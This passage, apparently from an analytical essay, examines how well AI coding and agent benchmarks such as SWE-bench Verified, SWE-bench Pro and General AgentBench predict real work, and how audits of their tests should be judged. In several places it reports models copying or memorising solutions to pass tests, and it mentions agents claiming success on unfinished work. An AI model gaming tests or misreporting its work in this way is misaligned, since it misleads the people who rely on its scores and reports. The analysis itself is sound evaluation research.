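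The number of tools may also matter. *HumanMCP* (2026), which has requests for 2,800 tools, found that with more than 2,000 of them, searching by meaning clearly beat both keyword search and showing the model every tool. Showing every tool may be best for a few hundred tools that depend on one another but become impractical for thousands.

With tool search, an agent's score depends even more on the harness. A developer can raise the score by writing clearer tool descriptions. Anthropic recommends names like `search_customer_orders` over `query_db_orders`, and keeping the three to five most-used tools always loaded. A test of an assistant that will search for its tools should use the same search system and tool descriptions as the finished product.

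General AgentBench is limited evidence about current products, because all ten of its models date from 2025 and it shows them every tool at once. Scores on tasks that need several tools have risen since. On MCP Atlas, GPT-5 scored 44.5% and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 62.3%, according to Scale AI's *Open-Sourcing MCP-Atlas*. OpenAI reports 67.2% for GPT-5.4, which newer models have since replaced. These higher scores don't show that the gap between small and large toolsets has closed, because a model can improve equally with both. But current agents may not lose the 10% to 31% that most of the 2025 models lost.

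### Opening up the requests as well as the tools

General AgentBench gives agents tools from several domains at once, but it takes its requests from existing benchmarks. A SWE-bench task is still a bug report about a particular project, and nearly everything in it suggests that the answer is a code change. Gemini 2.5 Flash made only about 5% of its calls on those tasks to tools from other domains, so it seems to have had little trouble recognising a programming problem. A more open-ended request, such as a user saying that the charts in the monthly report look wrong, gives the agent far less information about what kind of work is needed.

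The benchmark also inherits the faults of its sources. Its SWE-bench tasks come from the set in which OpenAI found many flawed tests, and models may have memorized the fixes. Flaws that affect both settings equally would not cause a drop in performance, but memorized fixes could hide one, because an agent that remembers a patch doesn't need to choose its tools well.

Some newer benchmarks use newly written requests from many domains. *T1-Bench* (2026) covers customer service in 25 domains, with conversations that mix several needs, and found that the 12 models it tested still had trouble coordinating tools reliably. *OmniaBench* (2026) covers 90 domains, divided into 354 narrower ones, and uses simulated environments in which the agent has to deal with users over several turns. HumanMCP's requests range from vague descriptions of a problem to precise technical commands, but language models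 wrote them to imitate different kinds of people. All three address a gap that General AgentBench leaves, but even a broad collection of invented requests can differ from what a particular product's users ask for.

A benchmark can cover many domains without testing whether ability transfers between them. The survey *Generalizability of Large Language Model-Based Agents* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) defines a generalisable agent as one that performs consistently well across different instructions, tasks, environments and domains, especially those missing from its fine-tuning data (the examples used to adapt a model to particular work). In the survey's example, a generalisable agent that learned to book flights on Delta's website should also be able to book them on the website of Frontier, a budget airline with different prices, seat selection and payment steps.

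By this definition, an agent needs consistent scores as well as a good average. GPT-5's scores in the general setting ranged from 27.4% on BrowseComp to 64.0% on MathHay, but it's hard to say whether that counts as consistent because the tasks differ in difficulty. It's also unclear from General AgentBench which domains were new to the models, since developers of commercial models rarely publish what they trained on. Sonnet 4.5 may have held up on coding tasks with 301 tools because it can apply its skills anywhere, or because its training included a lot of coding in cluttered environments.

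Zhang and colleagues complain that researchers use the word "generalizable" for very different achievements. It has been applied to an agent that picks up and places objects in several indoor settings, one that also does so outdoors, and one that handles travel, shopping and information websites. They propose that researchers place each claim on a shared map of domains and tasks, for instance "web, travel, ticket booking", and suggest starting from the official classification of North American industries. Such a map would make claims easier to compare, but it would give little information about what makes a task hard for an agent. Tasks in different industries, such as booking a flight and booking a hotel, may need almost the same skills, and two tasks in the same branch of software publishing may have little in common.

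They also distinguish an agent that generalises from a framework, or method for building agents, that does. The ReAct framework, for example, has a model alternate between reasoning and acting. Developers can use it to build a good household agent with household training data and a good web agent with web training data. This shows that the method works in both domains, but the household agent may still perform badly on the web. Similarly, a company that advertises one harness with excellent scores in coding, browsing and customer service may have tuned it separately for each. A buyer who wants a single assistant should ask whether the same model, prompt and settings produced all the scores.

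The most informative test of transfer would hold back a whole domain from development. A developer could build and tune the agent on coding, search and customer service, then freeze it. Someone else could then connect tools for another domain, such as laboratory bookings, and write the requests. If the agent did about as well as a version tuned for laboratory bookings, it would have shown some ability to handle work that nobody had prepared it for.

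## Comparing scores with results in real work

Predictive validity is how well a score forecasts results outside the test. To check it, researchers need both the benchmark score and a result that matters to users, measured for the same agents. For a coding agent, that result might be whether maintainers merge its patches or how many hours it saves a programmer, and a score may predict one but not the other.

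A benchmark can also rank agents correctly without predicting how well any of them will do in real work. The ranking is enough for someone choosing between two agents, but someone deciding whether to deploy an agent at all needs to know whether a score of 60% means success on 60% of real requests or on 10%.

### Patches that maintainers would merge

The most direct check on SWE-bench comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. In *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026; "PR" means pull request), Parker Whitfill and three colleagues had maintainers review patches from the benchmark. The maintainers gave the verdicts themselves, whereas FrontierCode builds maintainers' criteria into its grader.

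Two of the four maintainers work on the machine-learning library scikit-learn, one on the documentation tool Sphinx and one on the testing tool pytest. These projects supply 95 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. The maintainers reviewed 296 patches by five models, ranging from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and 265 of the patches had passed the benchmark's tests. The maintainers worked on GitHub as they normally would, and METR didn't tell them whether a person or a model had written a patch. METR told them to ignore the usual requirement that a patch come with new tests, because nobody had asked the agents to write any.

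Reviewers don't always agree, so METR also gave the maintainers 47 human patches that the projects had merged years before. The maintainers accepted only 68%. METR therefore divides each model's merge rate by 0.68, so a model whose patches the maintainers would merge for 34% of tasks gets an adjusted rate of 50%.

The adjusted merge rates were on average 24.2 percentage points lower than the pass rates (standard error 2.7). Without the adjustment, the gap was 34.9 points. METR concludes that maintainers would reject roughly half of the patches that pass the tests, even after allowing for inconsistent reviewing.

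Some of the rejected patches worked but were verbose or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke other code or didn't fix the bug. Wang and colleagues estimate that about 11% of passing patches are wrong, but they count only faulty behaviour, so one would expect maintainers to reject more than that.

The size of the gap is less certain than the standard error suggests. With only 47 human patches, the 68% could plausibly be anywhere from 55% to 81%, which would put the example model's adjusted rate between 42% and 62%. METR's confidence intervals don't include this uncertainty. The maintainers may also have recognised some of the old human patches, which would have raised the 68% and made the agents look worse by comparison.

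METR also assumed that maintainers would reject every patch that failed the tests. In a small check of failed patches, it found a valid patch for only one issue in 27, but it hadn't chosen those patches at random, and OpenAI's audit suggests that unfair tests are more common than that. The assumption probably lowered the agents' scores by a few points, but it can't explain why maintainers rejected so many patches that had passed the tests.

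Each agent in METR's study had one attempt at a patch, while a human contributor usually revises a patch after getting comments. Better prompts or a round of feedback might have fixed many of the problems, so METR doesn't claim that the agents were incapable of writing patches that maintainers would merge. The study also used a single harness, and its newest model dates from September 2025, so the 24-point gap is not an estimate for current agents.

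The gap also varied between projects, from 18.3 points for scikit-learn to 43.1 for pytest, so a team can't convert a pass rate into a merge rate by subtracting a standard amount.

### Whether the order of the models held

The same study gives some evidence on ranking. METR converted the results into *time horizons*. A model's time horizon is the length of task that it completes in half of its attempts, measured by how long a skilled person would take.

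| Model | Horizon according to the tests | Horizon according to maintainers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 31 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4 | 35 minutes | 4 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50 minutes | 8 minutes |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 came first by both measures, but GPT-5 fell from second place to a tie for last. It wrote much lower-quality code than the Anthropic models, and the tests don't measure code quality. The rank correlation between the two columns is about 0.46, where 1 would mean the same order. With five models, that number is very imprecise, and METR warns that the horizons are unstable because SWE-bench's tasks cover a narrow range of lengths.

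The comparison favoured agreement between the tests and the maintainers, because any patch that failed the tests automatically counted as rejected by maintainers. If the order can change even then, small differences in pass rate aren't a reliable guide for a buyer who cares about maintainable code.

### Acceptance rates on GitHub

Gorinova and colleagues report that the AIDev dataset contains 456,000 pull requests that agents wrote for live projects in 61,000 repositories, with acceptance rates of 35% to 64%. They contrast these rates with scores above 70% on SWE-bench Verified.

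The two rates are shares of different things, so the difference between them doesn't measure the gap between benchmarks and real work. SWE-bench counts every task an agent attempts, while AIDev contains only work that reached a pull request. If a programmer asks for a fix, sees that it's hopeless and deletes it, AIDev omits the failure. The programmer may also have corrected the agent's patch before submitting it. Both make agents look better in AIDev than they would if each request counted once.

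Other differences make agents look worse in real work than on benchmarks. Every SWE-bench task comes from an issue that maintainers wanted fixed, while a live pull request may propose something that nobody wants. Maintainers may also turn down a correct patch for reasons that don't affect a benchmark pass rate: somebody else fixed the bug first, the project is about to replace that code, or they have no time to review it.

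The agents and dates also differ, because headline benchmark scores usually come from the newest models in a carefully chosen harness, whereas pull requests come from whatever products people were using at the time. The kind of work matters as well. Shayanfar and colleagues note that companies using coding agents report acceptance rates that vary by type of task. The true gap could therefore be larger or smaller than the difference between the raw figures.

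A more useful comparison would be with pull requests that people submitted to the same repositories, in the same months, for the same kinds of change. In a different setting, maintainers in METR's study accepted only 68% of the human patches that their own projects had once merged, so an acceptance rate of 64% is not necessarily poor.

AIDev also records how long reviews took and how complex the code was, which a pass rate leaves out. A merged patch can still cause problems six months later. Gorinova and colleagues regard outcomes such as acceptance and later reversals as closest to the truth, but slow to arrive and hard to trace to a particular agent's decision.

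### Whether agents save people time

Measuring people's time captures both the hour an agent may save its user even if it fails to finish a task and the hour someone may spend checking its patch when it does finish.

SWE-bench Verified scores were a poor guide to whether AI would save developers time in a randomised trial that METR published in 2025. Experienced open-source developers worked on real tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly chose the tasks on which they could use AI. They took 19% longer when they could use it. METR says the slowdown surprised its researchers and other experts, partly because the best models of the time could complete 40% to 52% of SWE-bench Verified on their own.

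The result is now dated, since it concerns the tools of early 2025 and people who knew their codebases extremely well. After an update in February 2026, METR piloted a different design in November. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) randomly assigned people to work with Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5, and gave them all eight hours of active work to make the same model-training script run faster. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

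This is some evidence that newer models are more useful in practice, but it covers only one task, whose result can be timed, and compares only two models. It doesn't show how much time either model saved compared with working without one, so it neither confirms nor overturns the 2025 result.

### Longer tasks and work without a clear answer

METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) shows much stronger agent performance than its earlier maintainer study. According to the report, agents complete software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, as long as progress is easy to verify. Examples include rewriting existing software, finding security flaws and making programs faster. The agents were significantly weaker at tasks that require strategic judgment.

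*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) presents METR's latest evaluation of public models. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the evaluation includes far longer tasks than METR's earlier ones, and some abilities are still growing exponentially. The article gives a doubling time of four months for the time horizons in METR's earlier chart. The models again did worse on work that calls for judgment. METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. These are only two kinds of task, but they give reason to doubt that an agent that can finish a week-long software project can take over any week-long job.

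A horizon in hours is easier to picture than a pass rate, but it depends on how researchers time the human work. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, allowing for more uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The horizons were less stable, since an error in the human times as large as the usual difference between people would move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

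Multiplying task length by the same factor doesn't always add the same amount of difficulty for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, examined results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between two-minute and 30-minute tasks. Raising a system's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

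### How often agents finish a company's own tasks

OpenAI has estimated how often coding agents complete its researchers' tasks without human help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives these figures:

| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Success varied at least as much by kind of work. It was 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that runs finished models for users. Both are technical jobs inside one company, so OpenAI's overall success rate would be a poor predictor of how an agent would do on a particular job there.

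In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, technology writer Ramez Naam (2026) argues from such data that benchmark-based horizons greatly exaggerate what agents can do. He compares the task lengths at which models succeed 80% of the time. The horizons he derives from benchmark scores are 33 times as long as the one for OpenAI's internal work and 41 times as long as the one for Google's. He estimated the benchmark-based horizons from an index of general capability rather than using horizons METR had measured for these models.

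I think Naam is right about the direction, but using 80% as the threshold makes OpenAI's horizon look much shorter than 50% would. I took the midpoints of OpenAI's two bands as roughly 2.8 and 5.7 hours and drew the kind of S-shaped (logistic) curve that METR uses through the October figures of 46% and 35%. On that curve, success is 50% for tasks of a little over two hours and 80% for tasks of about 16 minutes. Success falls only slowly as tasks get longer, which suggests that many short tasks fail for reasons unrelated to length, such as an unclear request or a missing file.

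These lengths are rough because they come from a curve drawn through only two points. The benchmark-based horizons would also be longer at 50% success, so it isn't clear how much Naam's ratios would change.

### Tests based on paid work

Some benchmarks use work that people are paid to do. GDPval, from OpenAI, has professionals compare a model's report, spreadsheet or other product with one made by a person in the same occupation. The Remote Labor Index, from Scale AI and CAIS, gives agents whole freelance projects and measures whether a reasonable client would accept the result.

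A score of 50% on OpenAI's GDPval means that judges considered the agent's product at least as good as the professional's half the time, on tasks that came with instructions and the necessary files. The professional's job also includes finding out what the client wants and noticing when the files are wrong, so the score doesn't mean that the agent can do half of that job. A score on the Remote Labor Index comes closer to the share of projects that an agent could complete, but only for the kinds of freelance work in the sample. METR suspects that the lessons of its maintainer study also apply to GDPval-AA, a version of GDPval.

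Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six current models real tasks from Epoch AI's own work and judged the results by the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees. None of the six met that standard, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which lead the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined measure of performance on many benchmarks.

Epoch AI is a single research organisation, and work that falls below its standard could still be a useful draft. But the result illustrates the difference between predicting which models are strongest and predicting whether they can do the job. The index may have identified the strongest models correctly, but the first-place model's work still fell short of Epoch AI's standard.

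### What agreement between benchmarks adds

If the models that do well at repairing code also do well at browsing and mathematics, the scores may share a common factor, some general strength that helps with all of them. This would be convergent evidence that a benchmark measures more than its own narrow task. One way to write the idea down is

ln(p / (1 − p)) = b × (θ − d)

where p is a model's pass rate on a benchmark, θ is the model's general strength, d is the benchmark's difficulty, and b describes how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. If a single θ for each model fits its scores on many benchmarks, the common factor explains most of what they measure.

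Suppose that it fits perfectly, with b = 1 everywhere. A repair benchmark has difficulty 0, and the open-ended requests that a company's customers make have difficulty 4:

| Model's strength (θ) | Repair benchmark | Customers' requests |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 2% |
| 1 | 73% | 5% |
| 2 | 88% | 12% |

The benchmark ranks the three invented models correctly, and its scores correlate strongly with success on the customers' requests. Yet the best model, which scores 88% on the benchmark, fails at almost nine in ten of those requests. To predict the success rates in the second column, the company would need to know how difficult its customers' requests are. It can't learn that from any number of correlated benchmarks, so it has to try the agent on some of the requests.

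*General capability and capabilities generally have no good y*, an essay about the vertical axis of AI progress charts, argues that a higher score usually means a better model, but that a small step in score could mean a large step in ability or a tiny one. In the table, the first step up in strength adds 23 points on the repair benchmark and the second adds 15, although the steps are the same size.

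Even the ranking of models is reliable only to the extent that a common factor drives both benchmark scores and results in real work. Newer models tend to be better at almost everything, so almost any two benchmarks will correlate across several years of releases. But buyers usually choose between models released a few months apart, where this shared trend helps much less and specialised strengths matter more. One such weakness lowered GPT-5's place in the maintainers' ranking, and in HyWe's figures GPT-5.5 beats GPT-5 on one live-web benchmark and loses to it on another.

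The common factor also depends on which benchmarks are included. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found that progress had sped up on three measures concentrated in programming and mathematics. Developers have deliberately targeted these fields, where a computer can check answers and reward correct ones during training. Epoch AI warns that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are harder to check. If most benchmarks test checkable work, their common factor could partly reflect how much developers have trained models on such work. It might then be a poor guide to how agents handle requests where the user can't easily tell a good answer from a bad one.

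### How to test the prediction

In a good validation study, researchers would draw requests at random from a product's log, using a rule fixed in advance. They would keep the original wording and include vague requests and ones that users gave up on. They would then assign each request at random to one of several agents with known benchmark scores. All the agents would have the product's full set of tools, and some requests would go to people for comparison.

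The researchers would record more than whether the user accepted the result:

- how many minutes the user spent explaining, checking and correcting;
- whether the agent reported success on work it hadn't finished;
- whether anyone had to undo the work in the following months;
- whether the agent did any damage, such as deleting a file or paying for the wrong item.

The researchers would compare each agent's success rate with its benchmark score to test whether the score predicts how often the agent succeeds. They would also check whether higher-scoring agents did better, and whether the score and the model's release date together predicted the ranking better than the date alone. If they didn't, a buyer could pick the newest model without consulting the benchmark.

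A study comparing benchmark scores with results in real work would need about 360 separate requests per agent to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between agents that succeed on 60% and 70% of requests. More requests wouldn't make up for having few agents. With only five, a change in one agent's rank can completely change the correlation between scores and results, so a study of ranking should include at least a dozen, some with similar scores.

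A company that only wants to choose between two agents can run a much cheaper test, in which both attempt the same few hundred requests from its own users. The agents would work on copies of any accounts or files they might damage, and staff who don't know which agent did the work would judge the results. The company would then need benchmark scores only to help it decide which two agents to try.

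## Judging a critique of a benchmark

A report that 30% of a benchmark's tasks are broken is itself a measurement, and it can be wrong in the same ways as a benchmark score. The auditors may have picked unusual tasks, judged them unreliably, or drawn a broader conclusion than their evidence supports. The published audits of coding and web benchmarks are strong evidence that flaws exist, but much weaker evidence of how much those flaws change scores.

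### Which tasks the auditors examined

OpenAI found flaws in 59.4% of the SWE-bench Verified tasks it audited, but it audited only tasks that its o3 model had often failed. Applying that rate to all 500 tasks would give 297 flawed ones. The audit established only 82, or 16.4% of the benchmark, and left 362 tasks unaudited.

Those 362 tasks probably have fewer flaws, because models are likely to fail a task whose tests reject most correct solutions. A newer study, *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (Aggarwal and Hu, 2026), supports this. It had two language models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, read the description and tests of all 500 tasks. Each model had to decide whether the tests would accept every reasonable fix that competent developers might write after reading the description but not the tests. The study flagged a task if both models said no.

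In one flagged task, django-16667, the agent must stop a date field from crashing when someone enters an enormous year. The tests require the field to return exactly the text "0-0-0", which isn't in the task description. A fix that returns whatever the user typed, as the field already does for other invalid dates, stops the crash but fails the tests.

The two models flagged 117 of the 500 tasks (23.4%). They flagged 85% of the tasks that none of the 30 highest-scoring public submissions had solved, but 5% of the tasks that at least 90% of those submissions had solved. An audit of hard tasks will therefore find a much higher rate of strict tests than an audit of a random sample.

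Aggarwal and Hu also measured how often their method goes wrong, which few auditors do. On 206 tasks set aside for this purpose, the models flagged 89.3% of those that earlier human audits had found too strict and 4.3% of those known to be fine. These rates allow a correction to the raw figure:

true share = (flagged share − false-flag rate) / (detection rate − false-flag rate)

= (0.234 − 0.043) / (0.893 − 0.043) ≈ 0.225

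That is about 112 tasks. The correction assumes the models are as accurate on ordinary tasks as on these 206, which were unusually clear cases.

OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Pro also depends on which tasks it selected. Both of its reviews covered only the 286 tasks that an automated filter had flagged, so neither could find flaws that the filter had missed in the other 445. OpenAI also reports that no flagged task had "not broken" as the engineers' most common label. The filter may have been very accurate, or people may tend to find fault with a task when they know it has been flagged. Including some unflagged tasks, without telling the engineers which ones they were, would have helped distinguish these explanations.

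### Checking failures but not passes

Because the web audits described earlier reviewed only failures, their corrected scores assume that every recorded pass was right. Gan and colleagues raised GPT-5.5's best result on WebArena-Lite from 51 successes to 63 without reviewing the 51 passes. The true number of successes is

recorded passes + wrongly failed runs − wrongly passed runs.

With 51 recorded passes and 12 runs wrongly marked as failures, the correct number of passes is 63 only if no runs were wrongly marked as passes. If 12 of the 51 recorded passes were wrong, the correct number would still be 51.

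An error rate of 12 in 51, or almost 24%, is plausible. The experts in AgentRewardBench judged 21% of WebArena's recorded passes to be failures. At that rate, about 11 of the 51 passes would be wrong, and the corrected total would be 52. However, the agents in that study were much older than GPT-5.5 and may have had more undeserved passes.

AgentRewardBench is also the best support for the critics. Its experts judged passes as well as failures, and they still gave all four models in its WebArena comparison higher success rates than WebArena's grader did. The grader therefore probably understates success, but nobody knows by how much for GPT-5.5. Reviewing the 51 passes would have shown this, with less than half the work of reviewing the 114 failures.

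Dong and colleagues acknowledge that their audit can't estimate how often the graders wrongly passed a run. Anyone who uses its 15.3% error rate to raise an agent's score is assuming that all the passes were correct.

### Broken tasks that agents pass anyway

The agent-assisted review judged 200 of SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks broken, and the engineers judged 249 broken. If agents could never pass a broken task, the highest possible score would be

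(731 − 200) / 731 = 72.6% or (731 − 249) / 731 = 65.9%.

The best model passed 587 tasks, or 80.3%. The first count found 531 sound tasks and the second found 482. Even if the model passed every sound task, it must also have passed at least 587 − 531 = 56 broken ones by the first count, or 587 − 482 = 105 by the second. The real number is probably higher. For example, if the model passed 90% of the 531 sound tasks, it also passed 109 of the 200 broken ones.

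There are several possible reasons:

- *Some tests check too little.* This was the main flaw in about 30 tasks according to the agent-assisted review and 69 according to the engineers. Even if the model passed all of these, at least 26 or 36 other broken tasks would remain to be explained.
- *A strict test doesn't reject every correct solution.* An agent may happen to choose the name or wording that the test expects, perhaps because the rest of the codebase suggests it. On SWE-bench Verified, the top 30 submissions passed an average of 31% of the tasks that Aggarwal and Hu flagged, compared with 88% of the others.
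- *The agent remembered or copied the fix.* When Cursor closed off the project history and most of the web, Claude Opus 4.8 passed 73.0%, or about 534 tasks. A model with that score must have passed at least 3 broken tasks by the first count and 52 by the second.
- *The reviewers were wrong about some tasks.*

Calling a task "broken" means that the verdict on it is unreliable. A broken task may still be possible to pass, so subtracting the percentage of broken tasks from 100% doesn't give the highest possible score. OpenAI described the flawed tasks in SWE-bench Verified as "extremely difficult or impossible", yet the same article reports that GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks OpenAI had considered almost impossible. The model may have solved them from memory, but the passes still counted towards its score.

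### Errors that push in opposite directions

Tests that are too strict lower scores, while weak tests, memorised fixes and copied answers raise them. A reader therefore can't tell from a long list of flaws whether the published score is too high or too low. Two recent studies of SWE-bench Verified reach opposite answers because each looked for one kind of flaw.

Aggarwal and Hu looked for overly strict tests. Claude Opus 5.5 loosened the tests of the flagged tasks, and automatic checks confirmed that the unfixed code still failed them and that the human fix and earlier passing patches still passed. The researchers then regraded 2,186 patches, all from the top 30 submissions, that had failed only the tests for the fix itself, and 61% now passed. Counting all the patches that now passed as successes would give each submission another 33 to 60 tasks.

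In pylint-4661, a user wants Pylint to stop storing data in its own folder in the home directory and to follow a standard that puts such data in `~/.local/share`. The original test accepts only a different location, the cache directory, and none of the 30 submissions passed. All 30 passed a looser version of the test, but that version would also accept `/tmp/pylint`, which the issue doesn't support.

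Aggarwal and Hu call their gains an upper bound because loosening a test lets some bad patches through. As a control, they had the model loosen tests that neither judge had flagged, and 29% of the failed patches on those tasks then passed. Most of these came from five tasks. In four of the five, the patches the researchers inspected fixed the reported case but missed a related one. The control rate is still well below the 61% for flagged tests, so the flags do reflect a real difference between the tests.

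*SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) looked for weak tests. A language model wrote extra tests for the code around each fix. It then wrote plausible but wrong patches that passed, and added tests to catch them. The strengthened tests rejected 2,184 (19.8%) of 11,041 patches that had passed, and lowered the scores of 30 leading agents by an average of 14.6 percentage points.

Strengthening tests can make them too strict. When Yu and colleagues inspected their new tests by hand, they found that those for 53 of the 500 tasks required details of the human fix, and they corrected them. Some of the remaining tests are also debatable. One Django issue requests a change in how the software passes a database password to another program. The added test uses a password that isn't text, and it rejects 25 patches that don't convert it. Yu and colleagues' summary of the issue doesn't mention such passwords,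 so a reviewer might consider this test too strict.

Both studies regraded the same submissions from five agents:

| Agent | Published score | With looser tests | With stronger tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRAE with Doubao-Seed-Code | 78.8% | 87.8% | 62.2% |
| Live-SWE-agent with Gemini 3 Pro | 77.4% | 86.0% | 65.4% |
| Atlassian Rovo Dev | 76.8% | 87.6% | 61.2% |
| EPAM AI/Run with Claude 4 Sonnet | 76.8% | 84.4% | 63.8% |
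| ACoder | 76.4% | 83.8% | 61.8% |

TRAE's score could be nine points too low according to one study, or more than 16 points too high according to another. One correction changes failures to passes and the other changes passes to failures, so they affect different patches and can be added for a rough combined estimate. For TRAE, that gives 78.8 + 9.0 − 16.6 = 71.2%. The combined estimates for all five agents are between three and eight points below their published scores.

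That result is uncertain because Wang and colleagues estimated that weak tests inflated scores by only a little over six points for the agents they studied. If we used six points instead of Yu and colleagues' figures, all five agents would end up one to five points above their published scores. But some of the rescued patches would probably fail the stronger tests, and neither correction removes passes that came from memory, so we still don't know whether the published scores are too high or too low overall.

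### Wrong scores and wrong rankings

Even a large error in the scores changes the ranking only if it affects agents differently, and by more than the gap between them.

The number of agents that change places is a poor measure of how much a correction disturbs the ranking. Aggarwal and Hu report that 28 of the 30 submissions changed rank after the looser tests, by as many as ten places. But all 30 originally scored within 8.6 points of each other, so small changes in score were bound to reorder them. The rank correlation between the old and new orders is about 0.87, where 1 would mean no change. No submission fell behind one it had led by more than 17 tasks, or 3.4 points.

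Yu and colleagues report that UTBoost, an earlier attempt at adding tests, lowered the 30 agents' scores by an average of 0.7 points and changed the ranks of 24 of them, but the correlation between the old and new rankings was 0.98. With their own stronger tests, all 30 agents changed rank, the correlation was 0.82, and TRAE dropped from first place to fifth.

Critics should also compare the ranking changes caused by a correction with those caused by rerunning the same agents. Bjarnason and colleagues found that runs of the same agent on SWE-bench Verified differed by two to six points, enough to reorder much of a leaderboard whose scores span 8.6 points. Without that comparison, a reader can't tell how much a correction adds to the existing uncertainty.

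Correcting the grader doesn't remove this uncertainty either. After their review, Gan and colleagues counted 57 successes for GPT-5.5 without written guidance and 63 with it. The model succeeded at 20 tasks only with guidance and at 14 only without it. They report that a split at least this uneven would often occur by chance (p = 0.39), and they warn that leftovers from the previous run may have affected at least one task.

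Copying is more likely than a strict test to change a ranking, because some agents copy often and others hardly at all. The Decoder reports that Artificial Analysis replaced SWE-bench Pro with DeepSWE in its coding index in June 2026 because models had copied solutions. OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.5 rose from 65 points to 76 and overtook Claude Code with Opus 4.8, which scored 73. The two benchmarks also contain different tasks, so this change doesn't isolate the effect of copying. Rerunning every agent on SWE-bench Pro without access to the solutions would have measured that effect better.

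Removing flawed tasks can also make a benchmark easier. The top 30 submissions passed an average of about 75% of all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified and 88% of the tasks that Aggarwal and Hu didn't flag. The second figure is higher partly because the remaining tasks are easier. Aggarwal and Hu flagged 58% of the tasks that annotators expected to take a person more than an hour, compared with 13% of those expected to take less than 15 minutes. A cleaned benchmark is therefore useful for checking the agents' ranking, but its scores aren't directly comparable with the original ones.

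### When a more realistic test gives a lower score

Another kind of critique introduces a harder test instead of challenging the old benchmark's grader. When Scale AI launched SWE-bench Pro, it reported that leading models passed 23% of the tasks, compared with over 70% on benchmarks such as SWE-bench Verified. It concluded that there was a "critical gap" between what agents could do and what real-world development requires.

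That conclusion requires the new test to be valid, and OpenAI later judged about 30% of its tasks broken. But the broken tasks can't explain the whole difference. Even if no agent could pass any of them, a score of 23% on the full benchmark would be only about 33% on the sound tasks, still less than half the score on SWE-bench Verified.

The critique also assumes that the difference between the two scores comes from realism. But SWE-bench Pro also requires larger code changes, covers more languages, uses different projects, and was built with steps to limit contamination. A lower score could mean that memorization raised the older score considerably, or that the new tasks are bigger. These explanations have different consequences for a team that mostly wants small repairs.

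Treating the low score as the true one raises another problem. Eight months later, a model scored 80.3% on the same public tasks. Anyone who took 23% as proof that agents were far from ready for real development would need a reason not to take 80.3% as proof that they were almost ready. Copied answers and weak tests might be such a reason, but they would also count against using the benchmark to measure real work, whatever the score.

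The best evidence comes from studies that change one thing at a time. METR had maintainers judge patches that SWE-bench's tests had already graded, so only the standard of acceptance differed. Slinko and colleagues likewise changed only the number of messages used to make the request. By contrast, Online-Mind2Web differs from WebVoyager in its tasks, rules and graders, and General AgentBench changed both the prompt length and the choice of tools.

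A new test can also spread agents' scores further apart without being more accurate. VentureBeat reported that DeepSWE put GPT-5.5 sixteen points ahead of its nearest rival, and quoted a co-author who said that the benchmark reflects developers' realistic experience. A wide spread makes it easier to choose a winner, but it could also come from an irrelevant difference between agents, such as how well they guess the wording a test rewards.

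### Comparing the audits of SWE-bench Pro

SWE-bench Pro has attracted enough auditors to compare their results. The figures look broadly similar, but they count different things:

| Auditors | What they examined | What they counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, agent-assisted review | 286 tasks flagged by a filter | Tasks with any serious flaw | 27.4% of all 731 |
| OpenAI, engineers | The same 286 tasks | Tasks with any serious flaw | 34.1% of all 731 |
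| Aggarwal and Hu | All 731 tasks | Tests that demand unstated details | 35% |
| An independent reviewer | All 731 tasks | Tasks judged unsolvable | 15% to 24% |
| Datacurve | Repeated attempts at 30 tasks | Wrong verdicts | About a third of attempts |
| Yu and colleagues | 150 tasks that some agent had passed | Passes that fail stronger tests | Scores fall by 16.5 points on average |

The close match between the engineers' 34.1% and Aggarwal and Hu's 35% is weaker confirmation than it seems. OpenAI included tests that check too little, while Aggarwal and Hu counted only tests that ask for too much. Aggarwal and Hu also had no set of SWE-bench Pro tasks known to be fine, so they couldn't measure how often their judges wrongly flag tasks in that benchmark. The two audits may have flagged mostly the same tasks, or partly different sets of similar size.

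Datacurve's result shows why the denominator matters. VentureBeat gave its error rates as 24% for rejecting correct solutions and 8.5% for accepting wrong ones, and also said that about a third of the verdicts were wrong. If the 24% were a share of correct solutions and the 8.5% a share of wrong ones, the overall error rate would fall between them. Their sum is 32.5%, or about a third, so both are probably shares of all attempts. If so, the tests rejected more than 24% of the correct solutions, because only some of the attempts were correct.

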